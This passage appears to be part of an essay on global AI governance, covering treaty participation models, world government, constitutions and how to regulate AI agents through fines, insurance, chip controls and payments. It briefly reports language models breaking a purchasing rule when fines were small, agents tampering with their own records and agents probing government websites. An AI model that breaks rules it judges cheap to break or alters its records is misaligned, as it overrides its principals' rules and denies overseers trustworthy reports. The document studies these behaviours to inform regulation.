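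Each contribution is worth 100 to the world and costs 3.5, a net gain of 96.5. If all 100 countries contributed, the total net gain would be 9,650. With only four contributing, it is 386, or 4 per cent of that. Each of the 96 countries that stay out also gains eight times as much as each of the four that join.

A higher cost leads to a larger treaty but leaves less to gain from cooperating. If c were 89.5, 90 countries would join, since contributing is worthwhile only when nearly everyone else contributes too. Each contribution would then add only 10.5, so the 90 members would produce 945 in total. Even if all 100 countries joined, they would produce only 1,050, compared with 9,650 at the lower cost. Barrett similarly concluded that treaties attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

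The prospects for a treaty are better when only a few countries matter. If only the United States and China could build the most advanced AI systems, with b = 1 and c = 1.5, the stable treaty would include both, because neither would contribute without the other. An agreement may therefore be easiest to reach while control of AI is still concentrated.

### Penalties, payments and inspection

An outsider that joins the hundred-country treaty contributes 3.5 and gets 1 back from that contribution, so it loses 2.5 by joining. If members could impose a loss of more than 2.5 on countries that stayed out, every country would join. But trade penalties usually grow with the number of countries applying them. If each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.1, four members can impose a loss of only 0.4, while 26 can impose a loss of 2.6. A treaty that began with four members would therefore stay at four,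 while one that began with 26 would grow to a hundred. The founders could agree that the treaty takes effect only once 26 countries have signed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the use of CFCs to protect the ozone layer, and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Assadi counts the campaign against CFCs as a success of coordination without a world government. Advanced chips might give an AI treaty similar leverage. MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making them. But refusing to trade also hurts the country that refuses, so countries outside the treaty may doubt that the refusal will last.

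The four members could instead pay others to join. Each additional contribution is worth 4 to the four together, and an outsider needs only 2.5 to be no worse off for joining. If they paid all 96 outsiders slightly more than 2.5 each, the world would gain the full 9,650. Each payer would get about 36.5 and each recruit about 99, so everyone would rather be a recruit. One of the four could quit and expect the other three to keep paying, because each recruit would still be worth 3 to them. The scheme therefore works only if the payers can bind themselves in advance to pay.

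A country might also sign and then cheat. A secret cheat saves 3.5 and loses the 1 that its own contribution would have brought, a profit of 2.5. If inspectors catch cheats with probability d and the penalty is F, honesty pays when

d × F ≥ 2.5.

The penalty has to be at least 25 if inspectors catch one cheat in ten, but only about 2.8 if they catch nine in ten. Cheap verification therefore makes small penalties sufficient, but it cannot replace penalties, and it might even shrink a treaty that has no penalties. If better technology eliminated inspection costs and so reduced c from 3.5 to 2, two members would be enough to make the treaty worthwhile, and the other two would leave.

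Two countries that can watch each other may not need an outside enforcer. With b = 1 and c = 1.5, each earns 0.5 a round while both contribute. If one cheats and the other responds by stopping for good, the cheater earns 1 in that round and nothing afterwards. A country therefore does at least as well by cooperating as by cheating if there is always at least an even chance of another round. MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how many power stations it builds each year, and that China might do the same, since neither could easily hide them. Software improvements are less visible. Losing future cooperation also wouldn't deter a country that could gain a decisive lead by cheating.

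### Federation by consent

A federation could impose penalties through its own courts and taxes, without relying on each member's willingness to enforce them. Existing world bodies have very little of this power. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear power. It withholds that help from countries it believes are building weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the threat matters only to countries that want the help.

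Political units have tended to grow, from foraging bands to states and superpowers, and this trend might end in a single government, although Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. He thinks governing elites might gradually cede power as they come to think alike, citing the similar rules on human cloning in very different countries. A new religion or ideology might also unite countries that now seem permanently divided. Someone in 600 AD asking whether one state would control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the coming rise of Islam. The possibility of such a surprise is a good reason not to rule out a federation, but it doesn't give reformers anything they can act on.

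Members might also agree to a federation that is too weak to matter. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781 to 1789, the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was then one state or many. A world confederation like this would leave the participation problem almost unchanged, because members could still decline to pay.

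Authority could also grow out of a joint project to build AI. MacAskill reasons that whoever runs the first superintelligent systems has to decide whose instructions those systems follow, and the obvious final authority is the project's governing board. If the systems soon did more than 99 per cent of the world's work, the board would be something like a world government, even if the founders had only meant to build AI. The founders would therefore need to settle early who appoints the board and who can overrule it.

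MacAskill considers a joint AI project between the United States and China extremely unlikely in today's political climate, though Britain and France became allies after centuries of war. He thinks both countries could still gain from sharing the benefits, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous benefit is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. A smaller project among democratic allies would be easier to arrange, but countries outside it might try harder to build advanced AI first.

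Temporary terms can make a common institution easier to accept. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill thinks starting with interim terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States, and he recommends that new global institutions expire unless their members renew them. An expiry date protects members while they can still refuse to renew, but it may give them very little protection if the institution commands the only serious army.

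### Conquest and outgrowth

A country might also set rules for the others by becoming much stronger than all of them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how this could happen without a war. When countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. The essay represents this with

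Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and a sets the pace.

Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else has 40, with no trade or exchange of technology between them. By the time the larger bloc's output has grown tenfold, the formula gives it 86 per cent of the total. When its output has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent. (The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can apply only until physical limits slow growth.)

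The leader must start with more than half of world output, because the other countries could otherwise trade among themselves and form the larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought suggests the United States might reach about 70 per cent if AI had an effect like that of the industrial revolution on Britain, whose share rose eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Cutting off trade would cause them a temporary loss, since no country can make everything it needs, and making advanced chips requires steps in several countries.

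Technology would be much harder to contain than trade. An American AI company could earn a lot by showing German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots could build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many sales that would make the country richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Allied democracies might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, and so might a small group that had seized control of a government.

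Members of the winning bloc might worry that they will be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from doing the same.

Great wealth doesn't guarantee obedience either. Assadi notes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but that its nuclear weapons and its artillery near Seoul give it far more influence than this implies. Conversely, if only one nuclear power had a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, it might conquer the others without any economic lead. A reformer who helped a country dominate in either way would probably have little say in the rules it made afterwards.

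### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Countries sometimes fail to make an agreement that would benefit both, because neither can commit to keeping it in the future. Assadi describes two countries that both believe the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid the fighting. But the first country would then be stronger and might demand more, so the second may prefer to fight now.

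It could help if each country deposited money with a third party and lost it if it broke the treaty. In the treaty model, if inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a deposit of about 2.8 would be enough to deter cheating. The deposit would have to grow with the economy. If output doubled every month, a fixed deposit worth 10 per cent of a country's output would be worth only about 0.002 per cent of it a year later. The third party would also have to keep the money where neither country could seize it.

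MacAskill proposes a stronger remedy, in which two countries make all their military and police AI systems obey the treaty. If a government then ordered a forbidden attack, its own forces would refuse. Assadi discusses a similar idea, "treaty bots", which the parties would build together to enforce an agreement.

Each country would have to know what the other's AI systems were trying to do. MacAskill thinks this should be possible in principle once researchers understand a system's internal workings well enough. Inspectors would also have to confirm that these were the systems in use and that no others existed, and a copy of an AI system is much easier to hide than a missile. Governments might refuse inspections that exposed military secrets. Assadi suggests zero-knowledge proofs could help, since they show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

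Building the enforcer together also creates opportunities to sabotage it. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards harmful programs that look innocent, asked entrants to write software for an imagined disarmament treaty. The program had to compare an object with a real nuclear weapon and report whether it matched, while deceiving expert judges who read the code. The winner secretly changed how much of the data the program analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a weapon. A country could have used such a program to claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

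A programming language that allows formal proofs might have prevented that trick, though the parties could still misunderstand what their shared program was supposed to do. Large neural networks are harder to inspect than the contest's code, because nobody writes their internal rules line by line. Assadi is unconvinced by writers who expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily by showing one another their code, since such systems may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

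Even a perfect treaty would bind only the systems its signatories control. Two governments could make war between themselves impossible and still have no authority over a private agent in a third country. They would also need a way to amend the treaty, or their machines might keep enforcing a rule that both governments now regretted.

### The case for and against a world government

A world government could solve the participation problem. If it could tax or punish all 100 countries in the treaty model, it would achieve the full gain of 9,650, compared with 386 under the voluntary treaty. It could also settle disputes that might otherwise lead to war, which matters more as weapons become more destructive.

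The most serious objection is that such an institution might become a tyranny and stay one. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the leaders of a global totalitarian state would have no outside world to show them a better way of life. They could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival, and stagnation would help keep them in power. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

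A less malicious world government could still perform badly without competitors. Assadi cites Hanson's suggestion that it might "rot", as organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to do with age. The analogy doesn't tell us how fast a government would decay. It also conflicts somewhat with the fear of everlasting tyranny, because a government that decayed badly enough would presumably fall, though that could take centuries if nobody outside it were strong enough to replace it.

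How much we should value competition between governments depends on the kind of mistake we fear. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 20 per cent chance of choosing bad basic rules for their AI systems. The chance that all ten choose badly is about one in ten million, and the others could copy any that chose well. A world government would have a 20 per cent chance of choosing badly and nobody to copy. Now suppose each government has an independent 2 per cent chance of releasing something that ruins the whole world. With ten governments the chance of disaster is about 18 per cent, while with one it is 2 per cent. A global authority therefore looks most useful against harms that one careless party can inflict on everyone, and least useful where people still need to find out what works.

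Goldstein and Salib use a numerical example to warn about seizing power for good ends. Suppose a well-meaning group has a 20 per cent chance of taking over and steering society to half of the best achievable value, while markets and democracy are certain to reach 45 per cent. The takeover is worth 10 per cent on average. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes a failed takeover is worth nothing, though society might recover from one or end up under somebody much worse. The example still shows that a higher possible reward can be a poor reason to give up a system that works fairly well.

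Assadi suggests that coordination between governments may be a more promising goal than a single government. A world body with a narrow mandate, such as inspecting the largest data centres, is an intermediate possibility. Its safety would depend on whether its founders could hold their successors to that mandate.

### How long constitutions last

National constitutions have mostly been short-lived. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2009), Thomas Ginsburg, Zachary Elkins and James Melton found that those written since 1789 had lasted 17 years on average. They estimated that half are gone within 18 years and only 19 per cent last 50. The average ranged from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe.

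A half-life of 18 years implies a yearly risk of about 3.8 per cent, which is slightly below Gwern's figure for organisations in general and more than seven times Trammell's figure for institutions meant to last. If the risk stayed constant, about 15 per cent of constitutions would last 50 years and 2 per cent would last 100. The observed share at 50 years is 19 per cent, which suggests that the risk falls somewhat for constitutions that survive their early years.

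These figures overstate how quickly a founder's ideas disappear, because a new constitution often copies much of the old one. But they can also understate it, because a government may keep the text and ignore it.

In a letter to James Madison that MacAskill quotes, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Even without expiry clauses, constitutions have lasted close to 19 years on average, though their lifespans vary widely. The American constitution has lasted since 1789, and MacAskill thinks its founders' values could persist far longer if the United States were first to develop superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions around those values.

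Nobody knows whether constitutions would wear out with time or with economic change. If they wear out with economic growth, an economy that doubled every month would go through as much growth in about five weeks as today's economy does in 18 years. MacAskill suggests that laws could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Laws in a fast-growing economy would then need renewing very often, and human legislators might struggle to keep up.

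### Markets and democracy in layers

Goldstein and Salib would rather adapt markets and democracy than create one powerful global authority. They imagine people and AI systems living on many planets, some of which largely govern themselves, under a hierarchy of federations. Wider federations would demand less of their members. A planet could have detailed laws, while a federation covering much of settled space might set only the basic rules needed for peaceful relations.

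They think this can work partly because most harms are local. A careless driver endangers people nearby, and a local government can deal with that through taxes or lawsuits. The effects most likely to reach everyone are good ones, such as scientific discoveries. They also expect AI to make bargaining cheaper, which would help. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours would agree on an efficient amount of pollution, whoever had the legal rights at the start.

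Democracy would solve many of the problems that markets could not. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. That ability is more valuable when nobody knows what good rules would look like. A layered federation would also keep the advantage of the ten governments above, since its members could try different rules and copy whatever worked.

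But easier bargaining doesn't necessarily solve the participation problem. The fifth country stays out of the treaty because it gains from the others' contributions, and it would still gain if negotiating took no effort. A layered system also has its weakest rules at the widest level. That works much better for careless driving than for a dangerous AI system that can copy itself across borders, so the widest federation would probably need a few strict rules with real penalties. Goldstein and Salib's proposal therefore reduces the need for global authority but doesn't eliminate it.

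### Voters who can be copied

A democratic federation that includes AI systems must also decide which of them can vote. Copying an AI system is cheap, and its maker may be able to choose its preferences, whereas raising a human voter takes many years and parents have little control over how their children will vote. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters and running an AI voter on polling day costs $10. If each AI system had one vote, somebody with a little over $100 million could outvote all the humans. Goldstein and Salib warn that elections would then no longer give leaders a reason to provide public goods.

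The simplest proposed remedy is to deny a vote to AI systems that only carry out a particular person's wishes, since that person already has one. This seems right in principle, but officials would have to distinguish obedient systems from independent ones, and owners would have a strong incentive to pass off the first as the second.

The law could cap the combined share of votes held by AI systems with their own preferences. A cap would stop them from outvoting humans, but people could still compete to fill that share with copies of AI systems. If AI systems had 20 per cent of all votes and one party controlled all of those votes, that party could win with just over 37.5 per cent of the human vote.

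Limits on copying would address this more directly. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that the law could require random variation in the political views of new AI systems. If a million copies each chose between two parties, in effect, by coin toss, the typical margin would be only about a thousand votes, so their maker would gain very little. Officials would have to verify that the variation was random. The law could instead require new systems to hold basic liberal values, but whoever defined those values would have considerable power over future elections.

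They think many of these rules would need constitutional protection, because a majority that had gained power by making copies could otherwise repeal them. In a federation, members would also have to agree on the rules. If seats depended on population, a country that counted its AI systems as citizens would gain seats at the others' expense. Equal representation for each member, as in the United States Senate, would remove that incentive, but it would give people in small countries much more influence than people in large ones.

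Whether AI systems deserve a vote remains an open question. Goldstein and Salib think the answer depends partly on whether the wellbeing of AI systems matters morally. MacAskill describes one extreme in which people own all AI systems as they own software today, and another in which digital beings have full political rights and soon hold nearly all the votes. He thinks we don't yet know enough to choose, and recommends making laws on the subject temporary.

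### What governments have agreed so far

The most important recent agreement is between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Talks and warnings could reduce the risk that either government misreads an accident as an attack, but they don't oblige either to limit what it builds, admit inspectors or accept a penalty.

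In an earlier, narrower understanding, Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This committed both countries to a clear principle but gave neither a way to check that the other was following it.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. Countries that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't cover national defence, and it gives each country considerable freedom in how to deal with private companies. The parties meet to review how well the treaty is working, but they have no court that can fine a member for breaking it.

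The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel can assess evidence, and governments can discuss its findings in the dialogue, but neither body can order a country or company to do anything. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, expresses shared concern about AI risks but also creates no legal duties.

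The European Union's 27 members share an AI law that provides for fines, but they had already accepted a common legislature and court before they wrote it. Export controls on AI chips also have legal force, but a government imposes them on its own sellers, and a rival can respond by building its own chips. If several chip-making countries agreed to sell chips to any country that accepted inspections, the same controls could penalise countries that stayed outside a treaty and so encourage more of them to join.

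## Regulating agents that can move between jurisdictions

Even when governments agree on a rule, each still has to make the owners of AI agents obey it. Hanson wrote that this would require detailed monitoring and strong penalties, as well as global rules if the gains from evasion were large enough.

The condition that deters a country from cheating on a treaty also applies to an owner. With p for the chance of detection, F for the penalty and G for the gain, the owner expects to lose by breaking the rule when

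p × F > G.

If G is $100,000 and F is $1 million, the regulator has to detect more than 10 per cent of violations. If it detects only 1 per cent, the fine has to be more than $10 million.

Dispersed ownership makes detection harder. Suppose inspectors can examine 10,000 randomly chosen agents a year. If there are 50,000 agents, each has a 20 per cent chance of being inspected, and a fine of just over $500,000 is enough to deter violations. If there are a million, the chance falls to 1 per cent and the fine has to be 20 times as large. Regulators could use AI inspectors, whose numbers might grow along with the agents, but the inspectors would still need access to every owner's records.

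Those records may not be reliable either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) warns that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records. News of a violation can also come late. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

### How AI agents respond to fines

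Guerra, Parisi and Pi point out in *Liability for robots I* (2021) that the threat of liability does not deter a robot, because it has no freedom or wealth of its own to lose. A fine therefore has to deter the owner, or an agent that takes the owner's costs into account.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how agents count those costs. They had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time.

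The researchers then added that inspectors were unlikely to notice a violation and that the fine was $2,400. Seven models obeyed less often, with Gemini 3 Flash falling from 100 to 34 per cent and Gemma 4 from 100 to 48 per cent. The fine equalled what the company would save by breaking the rule, so the expected fine (p × F) was less than the gain (G) unless detection was certain. A model that did this calculation would buy the cheap toner. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

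The other five models still obeyed every time, and the test covered only one kind of purchase by an assistant whose instructions stressed low costs. But the result suggests that a legislature that announces a small fine and weak enforcement could get less compliance than one that just states the rule.

### Violators who cannot pay

The inequality also depends on the violator being able to pay F. Suppose the agent itself is liable and has only $50,000. It gains $100,000 by breaking the rule and can lose at most $50,000, so the violation is profitable even if detection is certain, and raising the fine from $1 million to $1 billion doesn't change that.

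This is true only if the agent has spent or hidden the $100,000 before a court acts. If the court could take the gain as well, the agent would risk $150,000, and detecting just over two-thirds of violations would be enough to deter it. A regulator can't rely on recovering the gain, because software can send money abroad in seconds.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed parties who cannot pay all they legally owe. AI companies can already be in this position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) observes that companies offering AI legal help are often young firms with little money, whose possible liability far exceeds their assets. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service.

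The law can instead hold a richer party responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests liability for those who design, deploy and supervise agents. Aviation offers a precedent for holding the operator liable. According to Guerra and colleagues, American courts have since the 1960s held airlines, and mostly not manufacturers, liable for accidents involving autopilots. Pilots have a duty to take over when the autopilot becomes unsafe, so the airline can help prevent accidents. The owner of an agent that makes thousands of decisions a minute may have nobody who can step in like a pilot, which is a reason to make the developer liable too.

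Rich owners can respond by passing the risk to poor ones. American oil and gas companies must seal a well at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later if they had changed hands, according to the NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that one small firm sold to another were the least likely to have been sealed, at a rate roughly 13 points below that of wells that stayed with a large firm.

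Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small operator can often run an old well more cheaply. But an AI company could similarly sell its riskiest agents to a firm with one rented server and no savings. A strict standard of care might have the same effect without any sale. *Governing AI Agents* warns that if the law expects more of specialised agents, companies like Google and OpenAI may leave them to poorer firms that build them less well.

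### Insurance, bonds and exclusion

Compulsory insurance makes a poor owner pay for possible harm in advance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers someone with $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000, because a court can take no more than $100,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000.

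Whether this makes people more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. If it can, reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves a person $500 in premiums, compared with an expected saving of $100 without insurance. If it can't, careful and careless customers pay the same premium, and insurance can reduce their financial incentive to be careful. Shavell concludes that it may then be better to require people to have a minimum amount of assets.

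Texas provides some evidence that requiring insurance can work. In 2001 the state began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage that exceeded their own assets. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and that they produced less, with larger firms that had better records taking over most of that production. Large drillers' violations of water-protection rules hardly changed, as one would expect if they could already pay for the damage they caused. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Unlike an oil well, however, an agent might move to a country that doesn't require insurance.

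*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how insurers can act as regulators by refusing customers, inspecting them, charging careless ones more and paying for safety research. Car insurers, for instance, fund a research institute that publishes crash ratings. A few insurers can organise this more easily than millions of drivers can, so regulation by insurers could help when millions of people own agents. Insurers can also fail badly, by charging too little to win customers or by helping customers hide information from courts.

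Trout recommends requiring the largest AI developers to carry insurance limited to catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own together. He works for an AI insurance company, though he also argues that broad, shallow cover would be worse. He acknowledges that insurance deals with accidents and cannot cover harm that policyholders mean to cause.

Insurers already sell policies for AI liability, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), which also warns that insurance alone may encourage carelessness. Insurers need to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to estimate both from an agent's observable behaviour and the setting it works in. But if agents can tamper with the evidence, owners will learn very little from their premiums about how to be safer.

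A bond avoids some of these problems. The owner deposits money before the agent starts work and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. To deter a violation that would gain the owner $100,000 and has a 50 per cent chance of detection, the bond has to be more than $200,000. It stays behind if the agent moves abroad, and the regulator doesn't have to find the owner to collect it. But it also ties up money that could earn interest. At 5 per cent, a $200,000 bond costs an honest owner $10,000 a year, which may be more than a small business earns from its agent. Shavell shows that the best minimum asset requirement is lower than the full harm for a similar reason. A higher one would keep out too many people whose work is worth the risk.

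Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, conclude that when precautions affect the size of the harm instead of its probability, it can be best to ban people without enough assets from the activity.

A regulator can also threaten to ban violators from future trade. Suppose the agent with $50,000 expects to earn another $200,000 in a market that bans violators permanently. Breaking the rule would put $250,000 at risk, so the regulator can deter the agent by detecting more than 40 per cent of violations. The threat works only if the agent can't return under a new name. If a new identity costs $100 and has the same earning power, the ban costs the agent only $100.

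### When an owner will move

A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Moving its owner's customers to another jurisdiction is much harder, which gives governments most of their leverage.

Let C be the yearly cost of obeying a country's rule, M the cost of moving away, spread over the years, and A the yearly profit the owner would lose by giving up that country's customers. The owner leaves when

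C > M + A.

Suppose obeying a country's rule costs an agent's owner $2 million a year, and moving the agent abroad costs $500,000. If the rule applies only to agents on servers inside the country, the owner can move the servers and keep every customer, so the owner leaves. If the rule applies to anyone who sells to the country's residents, and those sales bring in $30 million of profit, the owner stays and obeys. The same rule may not keep the owner in a small country. If sales there bring in only $1 million of profit, leaving costs $1.5 million in lost profit and moving expenses but saves $2 million.

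Small countries could improve their position by adopting one rule together. With twenty of them, the owner would have $20 million of profit at stake, although it would also have to deal with twenty sets of officials. But if obeying the rule meant giving up $40 million a year, the owner would leave even the large market. The rule would then have to cover the places the owner might go, which is Hanson's condition for global regulation.

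OpenAI faced a choice like this in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. The changes were a small burden compared with losing the Italian market, and probably compared with a similar dispute in every other EU country.

### When a rule spreads beyond the market that made it

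An owner who stays must also decide whether to follow the rule elsewhere. Write E for the yearly cost of applying it to customers in other countries and D for the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for them. The owner applies the rule everywhere when

E < D.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the result the "Brussels effect" when the rule comes from the EU. It depends on whether the market is large enough to keep the owner from leaving, and on how hard it is to divide the product between markets.

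Oil tankers are very hard to divide. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States required new tankers calling at its ports to have double hulls, whatever flag they flew. A ship can't change its hull between ports, so D was in effect infinite for any ship that might visit the United States. Governments adopted a similar international standard in 1992.

Websites are much easier to divide by jurisdiction, because software can check where a visitor is. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter followed the privacy policies of 693 websites for two years. Many American services rewrote their policies, but only a small minority gave Americans the protection that Europeans received. Most of the others limited at least some of the new terms to Europeans. Many people had expected the GDPR to become a global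 standard, and Google and Facebook did announce new policies that covered users everywhere.

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular sites from ten countries and counted connections to companies that track users. Visits from the EU countries produced about half as many of these connections as visits from elsewhere. Only 28 per cent of the sites showed a consent banner in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues therefore describe EU privacy law mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects Europeans without doing much for others. They also cite earlier work which found that sites for non-European audiences reduced their connections to trackers after 2018, so some of the protection may have spread beyond Europe in ways that consent banners don't reflect.

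A jurisdiction with a large market can therefore protect its own residents from foreign companies fairly well, but it can set rules for everyone else only when it is expensive for companies to make separate versions for different markets. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied similar reasoning to the EU's AI law before it passed. It predicted that requirements would spread more easily if making a separate EU version meant splitting a system early in development, or if complying cost little per extra customer. It predicted that outright bans would not spread, because a company can withdraw the product from Europe alone.

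Someone who wants a lasting influence on AI beyond one market should prefer rules about how developers build models to rules about what a screen displays. If a rule governs training data, making a separate model for other markets might require a second training run at $100 million, so a developer would follow the rule everywhere if doing so cost $20 million. But if a rule requires a notice telling customers that they are dealing with AI, a programmer needs only an afternoon to limit the notice to European visitors, and the company will do so if the notice loses it sales elsewhere.

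A rule also has to be enforced to work. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reaches this conclusion from Yu and colleagues' data. South Korea requires consent for tracking, much as the EU does, but 75.9 per cent of its most popular sites connected to at least one tracker, compared with 44.6 per cent in Germany. Only 1.8 per cent of the Korean sites showed a consent banner. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for processing data without a proper legal basis. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the only two countries with strong enforcement, Germany and Spain, also share the same law. But it fits the deterrence condition, in which a rule with p near zero has almost no effect.

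### Data centres and chips

If millions of people own agents, a regulator can't visit every owner. It can instead apply rules at places that many of them have to use.

Training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, so a government can find the data centre and identify the operator to fine. The operator can also see who rents its machines and how much computing they use, though usually not what a customer's agents are doing. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. Under a rule like this, a few cloud companies would check a large number of customers.

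Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. Anybody can copy the files of an open model, and may need only a single machine to run it. Licences do little to change this. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image models excluded people and companies based in the EU, but it couldn't stop a European from downloading a copy that somebody else had posted. Data centres are therefore a good place to regulate the creation of powerful models, but regulation there would miss agents that run on other machines.

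Chip controls apply one step earlier. A government can see what its manufacturers sell and to whom, and it can punish an exporter that breaks the rules. American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale. If a smuggler gains a tenth of the sale price, the expected cost of the maximum fine exceeds that gain once the detection rate is above 5 per cent.

Even so, detection seems difficult in practice. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024. That wide range shows how little anyone knew about where the chips were. Detection gets harder as chips disperse, because a chip can pass through several small resellers after the manufacturer's last record of it. A government that tightens its rules also doesn't recover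 the chips it has already let go, which may run agents for many more years.

### Payments and identity

Most agents that do business need to make and receive payments. Payment companies can see the amount, the time and the parties' accounts, and they can cut off a violator without going to court. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents. WikiLeaks said the next year that this had cut its revenue by 95 per cent. The case shows how effective this kind of exclusion can be, and how dangerous, since no court had found WikiLeaks guilty of anything.

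Owners can avoid a card network's rules by using x402, but x402 payments normally use a digital dollar called USDC, and Circle, the American company that issues it, can freeze the USDC in any wallet. In August 2022, Circle froze the USDC in wallets that the US Treasury had linked to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of digital money. An agent could switch to a currency with no issuer, such as bitcoin, if its customers and suppliers would accept one whose value changes from day to day. Using an open model makes little difference here, because the regulator acts on the money and doesn't need to know which model the agent uses.

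A payment record may still not reveal who is responsible for the agent. Tomašev and colleagues include verifiable credentials among the things an agent economy needs. These are digitally signed statements that others can check, such as a bank's confirmation that an agent acts for a particular company. Guerra and colleagues describe how the EU's abandoned idea of electronic personhood could have gone further by requiring robots to register, disclose certain information, hold a minimum amount of capital and perhaps carry insurance. Victims would then have known where to bring a claim.

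The state can run a register, but shops and websites have to enforce it. This suits dispersed ownership quite well, since each shop or website checks only the agents that come to it. But dishonest owners could rent a credential from somebody with a clean record, so the person named on it must remain liable for what the agent does.

Registers in different countries might also compete for agents by setting looser requirements. Shipping has had this problem for decades. More than two-fifths of the world's tonnage sails under the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which mostly register foreign-owned ships. Other countries responded by having their port officials inspect visiting ships, whatever their flag. A jurisdiction with a large market could similarly test foreign agents before letting them operate there, or recognise only the registers it trusts.

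### Systems that follow the law themselves

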